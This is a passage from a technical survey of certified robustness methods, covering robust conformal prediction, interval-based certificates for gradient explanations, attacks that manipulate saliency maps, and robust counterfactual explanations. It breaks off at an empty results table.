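The first runs the verifier at inference time on the incoming image. The original image lies within r of the incoming one, so the verifier's lowest score for the true label cannot exceed that label's original score. The set contains every label whose lowest score from the verifier is at most q. If the verifier's upper bounds on probability are 0.55 for dog, 0.80 for cat and 0.20 for fox, the set is again {dog, cat}.

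The second version runs the verifier during calibration and replaces each calibration score with an upper limit on that score in the surrounding region. Suppose the nine scores rise to 0.10, 0.20, 0.25, 0.35, 0.40, 0.55, 0.65, 0.80 and 1.00. The threshold is now 0.80, so a label needs a probability of only 0.2 to enter the set. The attacked image gets the set {dog, cat} without further verification. This version is faster in use, but the operator has to recalibrate to change the radius.

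Both guarantees still hold with a looser verifier, but the sets are larger. If the verifier could prove only that fox has a probability of at most 0.45, the first version would also have to include fox, and the set would give the user no information.

The table shows coverage under PGD and average set size for a target coverage of 90%. The Euclidean radius is 0.03 for CIFAR-10 and 0.02 for the other datasets. TinyImageNet has 200 classes. RSCP+ is an earlier method based on randomised smoothing, and PTT is an addition meant to shrink its prediction sets.

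| Method | CIFAR-10 coverage | Set size | CIFAR-100 coverage | Set size | TinyImageNet coverage | Set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal | 87.8% | 1.7 | 89.0% | 6.7 | 88.6% | 38.2 |
| RSCP+ | 100% | 10 | 100% | 100 | 100% | 200 |
| RSCP+ with PTT | 98.3% | 8.4 | 92.5% | 26.4 | 93.1% | 90.6 |
| VRCP, inference | 98.6% | 4.5 | 97.1% | 22.5 | 95.8% | 72.5 |
| VRCP, calibration | 99.5% | 5.0 | 98.3% | 23.7 | 96.5% | 77.8 |

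At these small radii, the guarantee makes prediction sets much larger. On CIFAR-10, the verified sets are at least 2.6 times as large as ordinary ones, even though PGD pushed the coverage of ordinary sets only 2.2 points below the 90% target. The verified sets' coverage of at least 98.6% is far above that target, which suggests that the bounds are loose, although a stronger attack might lower the coverage.

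VRCP also works for regression, where it widens the prediction interval. In one simulated multi-agent game, an attack at r = 0.04 reduced the coverage of ordinary intervals for the total reward to 74.5%. Verification at inference time raised coverage to 98.5% and widened the average interval from 0.49 to 0.86.

Allowing for sampling error can make prediction sets useless, as RSCP+ shows. The original method, RSCP, averages each score over Gaussian noise to limit how fast the score can change, then raises the threshold to match. In *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency*, Yan, Romano and Weng (2024) found that RSCP's guarantee ignores the error in estimating that average from a limited number of noisy copies. RSCP+ adds margins for this error. With the settings in the table, each margin is 0.058, and a threshold of 0.9 rises to 1.045. Since no score can exceed 1, the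 set contains every label.

### Training for smaller sets

Jeary and colleagues used networks without adversarial training and expect that it would tighten their bounds. Certified training looks like a better fit, since networks trained with PGD adversarial training are often hard to verify. Either method may have drawbacks. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* cites work in which adversarial training made networks less certain overall and enlarged their prediction sets even for unaltered images.

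Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*, build the bound into the network. Their networks have a Lipschitz constant of 1 by design, so moving the input by a Euclidean distance r changes each logit by at most r. They score a label with

1 − sigmoid((logit − b) / T),

where b and T are constants. The sigmoid's slope never exceeds 1/4, so the score changes by at most r/(4T). With r = 0.02 and T = 0.1, the method, called lip-rcp, adds 0.05 to the threshold. The same limit holds everywhere, so verifying at calibration or at inference gives the same sets, and neither takes noticeably longer than ordinary conformal prediction.

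On ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, r = 0.02 and a coverage target of 90%, lip-rcp returned 111 labels on average, which is still too many for most purposes. Its measured coverage was 97.4%. The comparison method was CAS, which *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) introduced to tighten smoothing bounds by using the whole distribution of noisy scores. With 1,024 noisy copies per image, CAS returned all 1,000 labels and took 7.9 seconds per image, against 0.012 seconds for lip-rcp. The two methods used different networks, so the difference reflects the training as well as the bounds.

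For users who prefer small sets, Massena and colleagues keep the ordinary prediction sets and bound how far an attack can lower their coverage. They count how often the true label would stay in the set even with the highest score an attack of a given size could give it. If that happens for 4,100 of 5,000 evaluation images, coverage on the 5,000 is at least 82% under any attack of that size. A statistical correction extends the result to new images, for all attack sizes at once. The evaluation images must be separate from the calibration images. Two earlier guarantees, one of them for CAS, overlooked this requirement and were invalid.

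A few methods aim specifically to keep robust sets small. Robust Conformal Training, by Yan and colleagues, penalises weights that give the true label a high score, which helps to keep the threshold low. PTT, from the same paper, leaves the network unchanged and rescales the scores so that fewer lie near the threshold and raising it adds fewer labels. Compared with RSCP+ alone, these methods made the sets up to 4.36 times smaller on CIFAR-10, 5.46 times on CIFAR-100 and 16.9 times on ImageNet. If RSCP+ returned every label, the best sets had about 2.3, 18 and 59 labels respectively. However, Jeary and colleagues found that PTT's results depended heavily on which images it was fitted to, and that it often still returned every label.

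Another line of work optimises the size of the prediction set directly. This size changes in jumps, so conformal training replaces it with a smooth count in which a label near the threshold counts as a fraction. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses a similar count to search for the input change that makes the set largest. A certified version would need an upper bound on the set's size. IBP could supply one by bounding every label's score, but none of these methods trains on such a bound.

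### Averages over people and over weights

Conformal coverage is an average over inputs. If a hospital's prediction sets contain the right diagnosis for 98% of patients in a group that makes up 90% of the total, but for only 18% of the rest, the overall coverage is still 90%. The robust methods allow for an attacker who alters every scan by up to the radius, but the unaltered scans must still be exchangeable with the calibration data, a condition that a new scanner could violate. The guarantee is also meaningless for out-of-distribution inputs, because their true label is not among the options.

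Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, accept a guarantee that holds only on average so that robustness certificates need less computation. They replace the slow test in randomised smoothing with a quick one, calibrated so that, on average, at most 5% of all inputs are approved even though an attacker has changed their prediction. On ImageNet at a radius of 0.14, the quick test approved 56% of images with 51 runs of the network each, while ordinary smoothing certified 70% with 2,000. Unlike the quick test, ordinary smoothing gives each certified image its own guarantee, apart from sampling error.

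A Bayesian certificate applies to a particular input and everything in the box around it, but it averages over weights drawn from an approximate posterior. If variational inference makes the Gaussian too narrow, the sampled networks' predictions vary too little. The certificate is still correct for that Gaussian, but the confidence it certifies is too high. Unlike conformal calibration, certification does not compare the predictions with fresh data.

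The two methods could be combined, because VRCP accepts any sound bounds on the class probabilities, including bounds on a Bayesian network's averaged prediction. A poor posterior would then make the sets larger without invalidating their coverage.

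## Gradient explanations that provably change little

A prediction set shows how certain a network is, but not which features its answer depends on. Many tools use the input gradient to identify those features, treating the ones with the largest derivatives as the most important. For an image, the derivatives form a heatmap called a saliency map.

Take the two-neuron network from the first section,

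f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

At (1, 0.9) both neurons are active, so f = 2x₂ nearby and the gradient is (0, 2), an explanation in which only x₂ matters. At (0.92, 0.93) the second neuron is off, so f = x₁ + x₂ nearby and the gradient is (1, 1), which makes the two features equally important. The output barely changes, from 1.80 to 1.85. The gradient of a ReLU network is constant within each linear region and jumps at the borders, so a small change in the input can produce a very different explanation.

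### Attacks through the input

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for such jumps. Their attack works like PGD, but it maximises the change in the saliency map and keeps only images with the original predicted label. A ReLU network's second derivatives are zero almost everywhere, so the attack uses a smooth approximation of ReLU to compute its steps. They then tested the altered images on the original ReLU network.

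In tests on 512 ImageNet images, even random changes of 8 brightness steps per pixel left less than 30% overlap between the 1,000 most important pixels before and after the change. Deliberate attacks changed the explanations far more. One moved the saliency map of a trailer truck to the cloud above it.

An attacker can also choose the new explanation. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, searched for an altered image x′ that minimises

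‖h(x′) − target‖² + λ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²,

where h is the heatmap and g the network's output. In this way they gave a photograph of a dog the heatmap of a cat. They attacked 100 images for each of six explanation methods. No predicted label changed, and the output typically moved by about 0.001.

They trace the weakness to curvature. The gradient is perpendicular to the surface on which the output is constant, so where that surface bends sharply, neighbouring inputs have very different gradients. Replacing ReLU with a smoother function when computing the explanation reduces the curvature, and it made the attacks less effective.

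Ghorbani and colleagues stress that the gradient is correct at both the original and the altered input, and that the fragility comes from the network. A linear model has the same gradient everywhere, so this attack cannot work on it.

### Attacks through the weights

The owner of a model can change its explanations for all inputs at once. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, fine-tuned three ImageNet networks with the ordinary loss plus a penalty on the explanation heatmaps. One version of the penalty made the heatmaps highlight the edge of the picture, whatever the picture showed. Another swapped the explanations for "elephant" and "fire engine" in images that contained both. The manipulation worked across the whole validation set and also affected explanation methods the penalty had not targeted. Accuracy fell by about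 two percentage points.

Heo and colleagues also trained a network on the Adult income data, and its explanations gave high importance to race and sex. After they fine-tuned the network, its explanations no longer did, while accuracy stayed essentially the same. A regulator who receives only the fine-tuned network cannot compare it with the original.

### What a gradient certificate bounds

Wicker, Heo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks*, bound the effect of both attacks. Let L be the quantity to explain, such as the logit of the predicted class or the loss, and let T be a box of inputs around x. The explanation at x is δ-input-robust if, for every feature i,

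max ∂L/∂xᵢ − min ∂L/∂xᵢ ≤ δᵢ,

where the maximum and minimum run over all inputs in T. Here δ is a list of tolerances, one per feature, and has nothing to do with the fair distance of earlier sections.

A δ-model-robust explanation is defined the same way, except that the input stays fixed and the weights vary. Each weight w can change by up to γ|w|, so γ = 0.025 allows changes of up to 2.5%.

### Intervals through the forward and backward passes

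To bound the gradient, the method first runs ordinary IBP from input to output, which gives an interval for the input of every neuron. The derivative of each ReLU is 1 if its input interval lies above zero, 0 if it lies below, and anywhere in [0, 1] if the interval contains zero. The method then runs the usual backward pass with intervals in place of numbers. It starts from the derivative of L with respect to the output and, layer by layer, multiplies by the weights and the ReLU derivatives.

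In the two-neuron network at radius 0.04, the sum x₁ + x₂ lies in [1.82, 1.98] and the difference x₁ − x₂ in [0.02, 0.18]. Both neurons stay active, both derivatives are 1, and the gradient is exactly

1 · (1, 1) − 1 · (1, −1) = (0, 2).

At radius 0.1, the difference lies in [−0.1, 0.3], so the second neuron may switch off and its derivative lies in [0, 1]. The gradient is now

(1, 1) − [0, 1] · (1, −1),

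which puts the first component in [0, 1] and the second in [1, 2]. The widths are δ = (1, 1). Only two gradients actually occur in the input box, (0, 2) and (1, 1). The gradient box also contains combinations such as (0, 1), because it bounds each feature separately.

Certifying against changes in the weights requires products of two interval matrices. Instead of comparing the four endpoint products, as in the previous section, Wicker and colleagues use a formula that is easier to train with. Write the matrices as A + E and B + F, where A and B are the centres, and the entries of E and F are at most R and S in size. Then

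(A + E)(B + F) = AB + AF + EB + EF,

so the product has centre AB and a half-width of at most |A|S + R|B| + RS. With fixed weights, R is zero and this is the rule for ordinary IBP.

The formula bounds the last three terms separately, although they depend on the same E and F. For the product of two numbers in [0, 2], it gives 1 ± 3, or [−2, 4], while the true range is [0, 4]. The paper describes the formula as exact unless one interval is centred on zero and the other is not. This example contradicts that description, but the bound is still sound.

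If every weight of the two-neuron network changes by at most 2.5%, both neurons stay active at the input (1, 0.9), and the gradient stays within about 0.1 of (0, 2) in each component. If the changes can exceed about 5.3%, the second neuron can switch off.

The calculation takes about as much computation as four ordinary forward passes. The same backward pass can bound gradients with respect to the weights. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) uses such bounds to certify robustness to manipulated training data, and *Certification for Differentially Private Prediction in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) uses them for privacy guarantees.

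### From the box to a certificate

A targeted attack succeeds if the mean squared error between the explanation and the attacker's target is within a threshold τ. To rule this out, the method finds the point in the gradient box closest to the target by moving each component of the target to the nearest value in its interval. If the error at that point exceeds τ, no attack can succeed.

Suppose an attacker wants the explanation (2, 0), which makes x₁ look like the only important feature. The closest point in the box [0, 1] × [1, 2] is (1, 1), with a mean squared error of (1 + 1)/2 = 1, so the network is safe against this target for any threshold τ below 1. The target (0, 1) lies inside the box, so the method cannot certify the network against it at any threshold. Yet no attack exists for τ = 0.25, because both real gradients have an error of 0.5 from that target.

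An untargeted attack only has to move the explanation far from the original. For each interval, the method takes the endpoint furthest from the original gradient, which here gives (1, 1) and again an error of 1. The method certifies the explanation if this largest error is below τ.

### Training towards a locally linear network

Gradient-certified training adds the widths of the gradient box to the ordinary loss:

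loss = L(f(x)) + α Σ δᵢ.

In the example at radius 0.1, with α = 0.5, the penalty is 0.5 × (1 + 1) = 1.

The penalty is zero only if the gradient is the same vector v throughout the input box. Between x and any other input x′ in the box, f then changes by v · (x′ − x), because the gradient is v all along the line between them. So f is linear in the box, and the gradient describes it completely. In the example, adding 0.1 to the second neuron's input would keep that neuron active throughout the box. The network would then compute 2x₂ − 0.1 there, and the penalty would be zero.

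This changes the function itself. In the first section, a different set of weights gave the same outputs in the box with tighter bounds. Those weights would not help here, because f has two gradients in the box.

If L is the cross-entropy loss instead of a logit, the condition is stricter. The cross-entropy gradient depends on the predicted probabilities, so it changes even in a linear network. With two classes, a ReLU network can have a constant loss gradient only where its logit difference is constant.

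Like the global fairness bounds, the penalty depends on scale. Shrinking all the logits by the same factor makes every δᵢ smaller without changing the relative importance of the features, so smaller widths do not always mean a more stable heatmap. The appendix sketches a bound for cosine similarity, which does not depend on scale, but the main experiments use mean squared error.

### Experiments on credit data and images

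On Adult and German Credit, Wicker and colleagues trained networks with two layers of 256 neurons. The attacker tried to force gender into the five most important features. Only gradient-certified training gave useful certificates, and it did not reduce accuracy. Its networks also resisted attacks best, although networks for German Credit were fairly resistant whichever training method was used. The test concerns attackers who make a model look biased. The certificates do not cover the opposite change, which a developer would need to hide bias.

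On MNIST, each of the 20 targets was a 5 × 5 patch of ones near a corner of the image. Accuracy fell by about two percentage points for every 0.01 added to the training radius. For the fully connected networks, the certificates held even at radius 1, which covers every possible image. Under the paper's threshold of 0.04, no input could move the explanation into a corner.

That threshold is hard to interpret. The patch covers 25 of 784 pixels, so a gradient of zero everywhere has a mean squared error of only 0.032 from the target and would count as a successful attack. The experiments may have used a different scale. For untargeted attacks, the paper describes its measure in two ways, as the size of the furthest gradient and as the width of the box, each divided by the size of the original gradient. Under either description, reversing the sign of every derivative would not exceed the threshold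 of 2.

Wicker and colleagues ran the medical experiments on small images from MedMNIST with a convolutional network. They trained with r = γ = 0.01 and tested with both at 0.025.

- On DermaMNIST, colour images of skin conditions, all robustness measures improved considerably, and accuracy fell by 5%.
- On PneumoniaMNIST, chest X-rays, accuracy fell by 3%. The ordinary network already resisted most attacks, but the method could not certify its explanations.
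- On BloodMNIST, images of blood cells, the share of images with a certificate against input attacks rose from 0% to 73%, but accuracy fell by 20%.

Whether the ordinary pneumonia network is robust remains unknown, as it does for the PGD-trained classifiers in the first section. Gradient-certified training produces a different network and answers the question only for that one.

Other ways of stabilising gradients gave weaker certificates. On MNIST at radius 0.0125, the next best method penalised the size of the gradient at a slightly noisy input. Penalising curvature and training adversarially against changes in the gradient improved resistance to attacks but gave fewer certificates.

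### Stable gradients and stable predictions

Gradient-certified training also gave the MNIST networks substantial certified accuracy, although its loss contains no bound on the prediction. A bound on the gradient also limits how far the output can move. In the two-neuron example, the largest derivatives are 1 and 2, so within radius 0.1 the output changes by at most 0.1 × (1 + 2) = 0.3. The output therefore stays within [1.5, 2.1], which is slightly tighter than the [1.4, 2.1] from IBP.

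However, a stable gradient does not guarantee a stable prediction. Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019) point out in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* that a stable gradient can be large. A linear classifier with large weights has a perfectly stable gradient, but a small change in the input can flip its prediction.

Conversely, certified training for predictions also makes explanations more stable. On PneumoniaMNIST, it reduced the average width δᵢ from 10.2 to 0.026. Wicker and colleagues report that their own training method was still better by two orders of magnitude. Some of this improvement may come from smaller gradients rather than more stable ones.

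### Finding bias that the researchers planted

To test whether explanations reveal bias, Wicker and colleagues corrupted the labels of Adult and German Credit. They gave a random share p of the majority group positive labels and the same share of the minority group negative ones. They then trained networks on these data and measured how much of the total gradient fell on the sensitive feature,

|vⱼ| / Σ |vᵢ|.

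As p rose, this share grew much more clearly with gradient-certified training than with the other methods, probably because networks trained this way are locally linear. If such a network relies on gender, the gradient reflects this at most inputs, whereas in an ordinary network the gradient may be small at the input and large a short distance away.

The researchers created the bias in this study by tying the labels directly to the group, and nobody tried to hide it. Bias that works through other features, such as occupation, would show up less in the gradient for gender. Wicker and colleagues advise using the method alongside a full fairness evaluation.

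### Keeping networks off misleading features

A network may learn to recognise pneumonia from a hospital's tag on the X-ray. If someone marks such irrelevant regions in the training images, a penalty can push the gradient there towards zero. But a gradient that is small at a training image may be large at a slightly altered copy. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025) therefore penalises the largest gradient on the marked features under any change to those features up to a given radius. One version searches for this maximum with an attack, and another bounds it with intervals.

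The table shows each network's accuracy on the group of images where it does worst. The two "Decoy" data sets contain artificial shortcuts, while ISIC (skin lesions) and Plant contain real photographs. The "Earlier best" method combines the gradient penalty with IBP bounds on the output.

| Data | Ordinary | Gradient penalty | Earlier best | Attack version | Interval version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
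| Decoy MNIST | 22.4% | 85.4% | 88.1% | 89.5% | 94.7% |
| Decoy DERM | 48.4% | 68.3% | 70.1% | 70.5% | 78.1% |
| ISIC | 51.7% | 63.0% | 70.9% | 66.7% | 71.5% |
| Plant | 52.5% | 64.8% | 76.0% | 79.2% | 82.3% |

The interval version did best on three of the four data sets, but on ISIC the sampling version, which tries random changes, reached 78.2%. The average width of the gradient intervals on the marked features fell from about 500 to 0.93 on Decoy MNIST but rose from 0.42 to 0.90 on ISIC, so narrower intervals do not explain every gain in accuracy. Ghitu and colleagues ran only the sampling and attack versions on larger networks such as ResNet-18 and BERT.

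The paper's printed formula for the interval version does not match its objective. The formula bounds how far the gradient can move from its value at the image, while the objective concerns the gradient's size. A linear network that relies entirely on the hospital tag has a constant gradient, so the printed penalty would be zero.

### Other guarantees for saliency maps

Wicker and colleagues describe their certificates as the first for explanations of general neural networks. Lee and colleagues had already certified a radius within which the gradient of a ReLU network does not change at all. Around each input, they compute the distance to the nearest point at which any neuron switches,

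min |z| / ‖∇z‖,

where z is the neuron's input and the minimum runs over all hidden neurons. In the two-neuron example this is 0.1/√2, or about 0.07 in Euclidean distance. Their training widens these regions, and it scales to residual networks on images of 299 × 299 pixels. But the certified region ends as soon as one neuron can switch, even if that neuron hardly affects the gradient. An interval certificate allows the switch and bounds its effect.

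*Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (Levine, Singla and Feizi, 2019) applies randomised smoothing to saliency maps. The method scores the most important pixels 1 and the rest 0 in each of many noisy copies of an image, then averages the scores. Its certificate is a lower bound on how many of the K highest-scoring pixels stay in the top K under any attack of a given Euclidean size.

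Suppose K = 10, the noise has standard deviation 0.3 and the attacker can move the image by 0.03. If the 6th-ranked pixel has an average score of 0.80 and the 14th-ranked has less than 0.74, at least six of the ten pixels stay in the top ten. This calculation ignores sampling error. With 50 noisy copies, each score for an ImageNet picture has a margin of error of 0.395, so Levine and colleagues use 8,192 copies, which reduces it to 0.031.

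This certificate works for any network and for explanations other than gradients, but it has the usual limits of randomised smoothing. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) extends the approach to certify each pixel separately. *A Practical Upper Bound for the Worst-Case Attribution Deviations* (2023) instead approximates the change in the explanation with a first-order Taylor series, so an attack could in principle exceed its bound.

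### Stable explanations can still mislead

An unchanging heatmap is useless if it highlights the wrong things. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) notes that a constant explanation is the least sensitive one possible. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) warns that a very stable map can highlight a misleading region. *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness* (2022) argues that explanations should be stable only where the model is stable, because otherwise they hide what the model does.

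Making an explanation more stable can also make it more faithful. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) gives an example in which the gradient flips between (1, 0) and (0, 1) as the input crosses narrow bands. The function depends on both features, but the gradient at any point shows only one. Averaging the gradient over a wide region gives about (0.5, 0.5), which is more stable and more faithful.

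Gradient-certified training avoids part of the conflict between faithfulness and robustness because it changes the network without changing the explanation method. According to *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (2024), an explanation can be fully faithful and fully robust only if the function has constant gradients. The training pushes the network towards constant gradients, which lowers accuracy on tasks that need a more curved function.

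Even a linear model can have a misleading gradient, as Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, show with a bank that discriminates against women. Its model gives gender a weight of 0.9 and income 0.1. The bank then adds a third feature, taxes paid, which is always 0.4 times income, and adds

1,000 × (0.4 × income − taxes)

to the score. This term is zero for every real applicant, so no decision changes. But the gradient for gender, income and taxes is now (0.9, 400.1, −1,000), and gender looks irrelevant. The gradient is the same everywhere, so the explanation is perfectly input-robust, with δ = 0 at any radius.

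Certificates against changes in the weights would not detect the trick either. They cover changes of a few per cent of each weight, so they allow no change to a weight of zero, like the original weight on taxes. Wicker and colleagues acknowledge that there will always be a network outside the certified range with a corrupted explanation.

The example works because the gradient also reflects imaginary applicants whose taxes do not match their income. Anders and colleagues prove that similar manipulations exist for nonlinear classifiers whenever the data occupy only a small part of the input space. Their remedy keeps only the part of the gradient along directions in which real data vary. In the example, this gives about (0.90, 0.09, 0.03) for both the original and the manipulated model, and gender is again the most important feature.

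Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Robustness* that common robustness measures largely ignore changes in the network's output, and so count the network's weaknesses as weaknesses of the explanation method. The interval certificate also ignores the output. It covers every input in the box, including those with a different prediction, for which a different explanation may be correct. It is therefore harder to obtain than a certificate restricted to inputs with the same prediction.

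It also covers only gradients within the box and quantities computed from them. Integrated gradients, another common method, averages the gradient along a line from a reference input, such as a black image, to the actual image. Most of that line lies outside a small box around the actual image. Heatmaps for models such as CLIP, which matches images with text, can come from similarity scores between image patches and words rather than from gradients. In *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, Babadi and Karimipour (2026) redirected such heatmaps to irrelevant regions without changing the predictions.

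The method of Wicker and colleagues is also limited by network size. Their largest networks had just over half a million parameters, and they could not certify standard image classifiers such as VGG16 because the interval bounds become too loose. The method handles fully connected and convolutional layers but not pooling or batch normalisation.

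## Guarantees for counterfactual and feature-subset explanations

A gradient shows how sensitive a prediction is to each feature. A rejected loan applicant may find it more useful to know what would have led to approval, or which few features settled the decision. Researchers have developed guarantees for these explanations too. Most come from checking a finished network, but a few methods train the network with the guarantee as a goal.

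### Advice that retraining can invalidate

A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of an input that gets a different prediction, such as a rejected loan application that would have been accepted with a higher income. Most methods look for the smallest sufficient change, so their counterfactuals lie very close to the decision boundary. If the bank retrains its model while the applicant is working towards the higher income, the boundary can shift slightly, and the bank may reject the applicant again.

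*Interval Abstractions for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, 2024) represents the possible retrained models by an interval [θ − δ, θ + δ] around each weight θ, where δ is now the largest change in any weight. A counterfactual is robust if every model with weights in these intervals gives it the desired outcome.

Suppose a model accepts applicants whose income minus debt is at least 0, with both features scaled to between 0 and 1. An applicant with a debt of 0.7 and an income of 0.5 needs an income of 0.7 to be accepted. With δ = 0.1, the strictest model in the box gives income a weight of 0.9 and debt a weight of 1.1. At an income of 0.7, its score is 0.63 − 0.77 = −0.14, so it rejects the applicant. At 0.86, its score is just above 0, so every model in the box accepts. The robust advice is therefore to raise income by 0.36 instead of 0.20.

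Intervals over weights lose less precision than intervals over inputs, which are loose because neurons share the same changing inputs. When the input is fixed and the weights vary, each neuron in the first layer has its own weights, so IBP is exact for a network with one hidden layer. With a second hidden layer, neurons again share changing inputs, and the bounds become loose. Jiang and colleagues avoid this looseness by using mixed-integer programming on networks with two hidden layers of 6 to 20 neurons. Marzari, Leofante and colleagues (2024), in *Rigorous Probabilistic Guarantees for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*, prove that the exact problem is NP-complete and offer probabilistic estimates for larger networks.

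### Searching for robust advice on a fixed network

The simplest algorithm of Jiang and colleagues takes a counterfactual from any existing method and tests it. If the test fails, the algorithm allows a larger change and tries again, up to a set number of times. Another algorithm, RNCE, searches the training data for the nearest person whom every model in the box accepts. It can then move from that person towards the applicant in small steps, keeping the closest point that passes the test. RNCE always finds a robust counterfactual if the training data contain at least one such person.

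Jiang, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Robust and Plausible Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks via Robust Optimisation*, alternate between finding the closest counterfactual that every model on a short list accepts and finding the model in the box that rejects it most strongly. They add that model to the list and repeat until no model in the box rejects the counterfactual.

On four data sets, including Adult, ordinary counterfactuals soon lost their certificates as δ grew, while all of RNCE's remained certified up to the target δ. Choosing δ is harder. The bank can measure how far the weights usually move if it only fine-tunes its model on new data, but retraining from scratch can move them arbitrarily far. For example, swapping two hidden neurons leaves the network's output unchanged but can put its weights far outside the box.

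For retraining from scratch, Jiang and colleagues choose the smallest δ at which all counterfactuals for a validation set remain valid under ten retrained models. This δ was small, about the size needed for fine-tuning on 2% of the new data. The certificate is therefore conservative within its box, but the evidence that it helps outside the box is only empirical.

Some such limit is unavoidable because, according to *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks With Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023), for any counterfactual one can design a model quite similar to the original that invalidates it. A certificate over a weight box implies only that any such model lies outside the box.

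### Training the network and its advice together

Some networks have no robust counterfactual. Meyer, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Verified Training for Counterfactual Explanation Robustness under Data Shift*, give an example with three equally accurate linear models, whose scores are x₁ − x₂ − 1.5, x₁ − x₂ − 2 and x₁ − x₂ − 2.5. Each weight and the constant may change by up to 2, and the input is (4, 1). The first model has no robust counterfactual, because the allowed changes can turn it into a model that gives every input a score of +0.5. The nearest robust counterfactual is (0, 0) for the second model and (0, 0.5) for the third, which is closer to the input.

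Their method, VeriTraCER, therefore trains the classifier together with a second network, the generator, which produces the counterfactuals. Let x′ be the generator's counterfactual for x. The robustness loss is

L_R = max (f′(x′) − target)²,

where f′ is the output of a possible retrained model, the target is the opposite class, and the maximum runs over all models in the weight box that still give x its original prediction. If a retrained model already accepts the applicant, the advice no longer matters. The two training losses are

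classifier: λ₁ · prediction error + λ₂ · L_R

generator: λ₃ · distance from x + λ₄ · failure to change the prediction + λ₂ · L_R.

Computing the exact maximum takes too much computation, so training uses an upper bound. IBP gives one but ignores the condition on x. For example, with the same box, the linear model x₁ − x₂ − 2 gives the input (4, 1) a score of 1 and the counterfactual (−4, −1) a score of −5. IBP's upper bound on the counterfactual's score is 7, reached with weights of −1 and −3 and a constant of 0. But a model with those parameters gives the original input a score of −7, which changes its prediction, so the condition on x excludes that model.

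Meyer and colleagues' own bound, Simul-CROWN, includes the condition that the original input's score is at least 0. For a model with weights w₁ and w₂ and constant b, this means 4w₁ + w₂ + b ≥ 0. The counterfactual's score, −(4w₁ + w₂) + b, is then at most 2b. Since b cannot exceed 0, the bound falls from 7 to 0, which is on the decision boundary.

The table compares VeriTraCER with CounterNet, which trains the same pair of networks without L_R, and with ROAR and SNS, which search on a fixed network. The tasks are to predict repayment of home-equity loans (HELOC), defaults on Taiwanese credit cards (TC) and passes in online courses (OULA). The last two columns give the share of counterfactuals that stayed valid for other trained models.

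| Data | Method | Certified | New random start | 1% of data removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | VeriTraCER | 70.2% | 93% | 86% |
| HELOC | CounterNet | 26.3% | 92% | 91% |
| HELOC | ROAR | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| HELOC | SNS | 0% | 90% | 94% |
| TC | VeriTraCER | 81.1% | 88% | 97% |
| TC | CounterNet | 0% | 82% | 96% |
| TC | ROAR | 0% | 44% | 88% |
| TC | SNS | 0% | 98% | 100% |
| OULA | VeriTraCER | 97.0% | 94% | 96% |
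| OULA | CounterNet | 0% | 92% | 97% |
| OULA | ROAR | 0% | 93% | 95% |
| OULA | SNS | 0% | 80% | 90% |

The share of counterfactuals that are certified is a poor indicator of how many stay valid after full retraining. On TC, none of SNS's counterfactuals were certified, yet almost all stayed valid. Retraining from a new random initialization can put the weights far outside the box that VeriTraCER's certificates cover.

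Fine-tuning on new data is closer to the case the certificates cover. On fetal heart recordings, 98.7% of VeriTraCER's counterfactuals stayed valid after fine-tuning, compared with 98.1% for CounterNet, 57.0% for ROAR and 40.7% for SNS. CounterNet also trains the two networks together, so most of VeriTraCER's advantage over ROAR and SNS seems to come from this joint training.

VeriTraCER's counterfactuals are harder to act on because they require larger changes to the input. On the fetal heart data, they were 6.6 times as far from the original input as those of SNS, though CounterNet's were almost as far as VeriTraCER's. Training on HELOC took about 14 minutes instead of one, but generating each counterfactual then took less than a millisecond, compared with about three to six seconds for ROAR and SNS.

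When Meyer and colleagues certified with Simul-CROWN, training with that tighter bound instead of plain IBP lowered the certified share from 90.2% to 81.3% on TC and raised it from 88.0% to 97.0% on OULA. Accuracy differed by less than one percentage point.

### Training a network to ignore marked features

A person can also supply the explanation by marking irrelevant features, such as the hospital tag on an X-ray in the previous section. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) shows why penalising the gradient with respect to those features may not work. Suppose a feature t is 1 if the tag is present and 0 if it is absent, and the network outputs 3t² − 2t³. The gradient is zero at both values, so the penalty is zero on every training image. But the output rises from 0 to 1 when the tag appears, so it depends entirely on the tag. A gradient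 penalty can prevent this only if something else, such as a strong penalty on the weights, keeps the network very smooth.

Heo and colleagues instead vary the marked features during training. If m is a mask with 1 for each irrelevant feature and 0 elsewhere, the loss is

ℓ(f(x), y) + α · max ℓ(f(x + e ⊙ m), y),

where each entry of e is at most r in size and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. One version searches for the maximum with PGD. The other bounds it with IBP, using a box that has half-width r in the marked features and zero in the rest.

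They tested the method on four data sets with known shortcuts and used IBP on three of them. In Decoy-MNIST, a coloured patch next to each digit indicates the digit's label during training but is misleading at test time. In Plant, networks tend to predict the health of a leaf from its background. In ISIC, about half the images of non-cancerous skin lesions contain a coloured patch. For these three data sets, the table shows each network's accuracy on the group of images where it did worst.

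| Training | Decoy-MNIST | Plant | ISIC |
|---|---|---|---|
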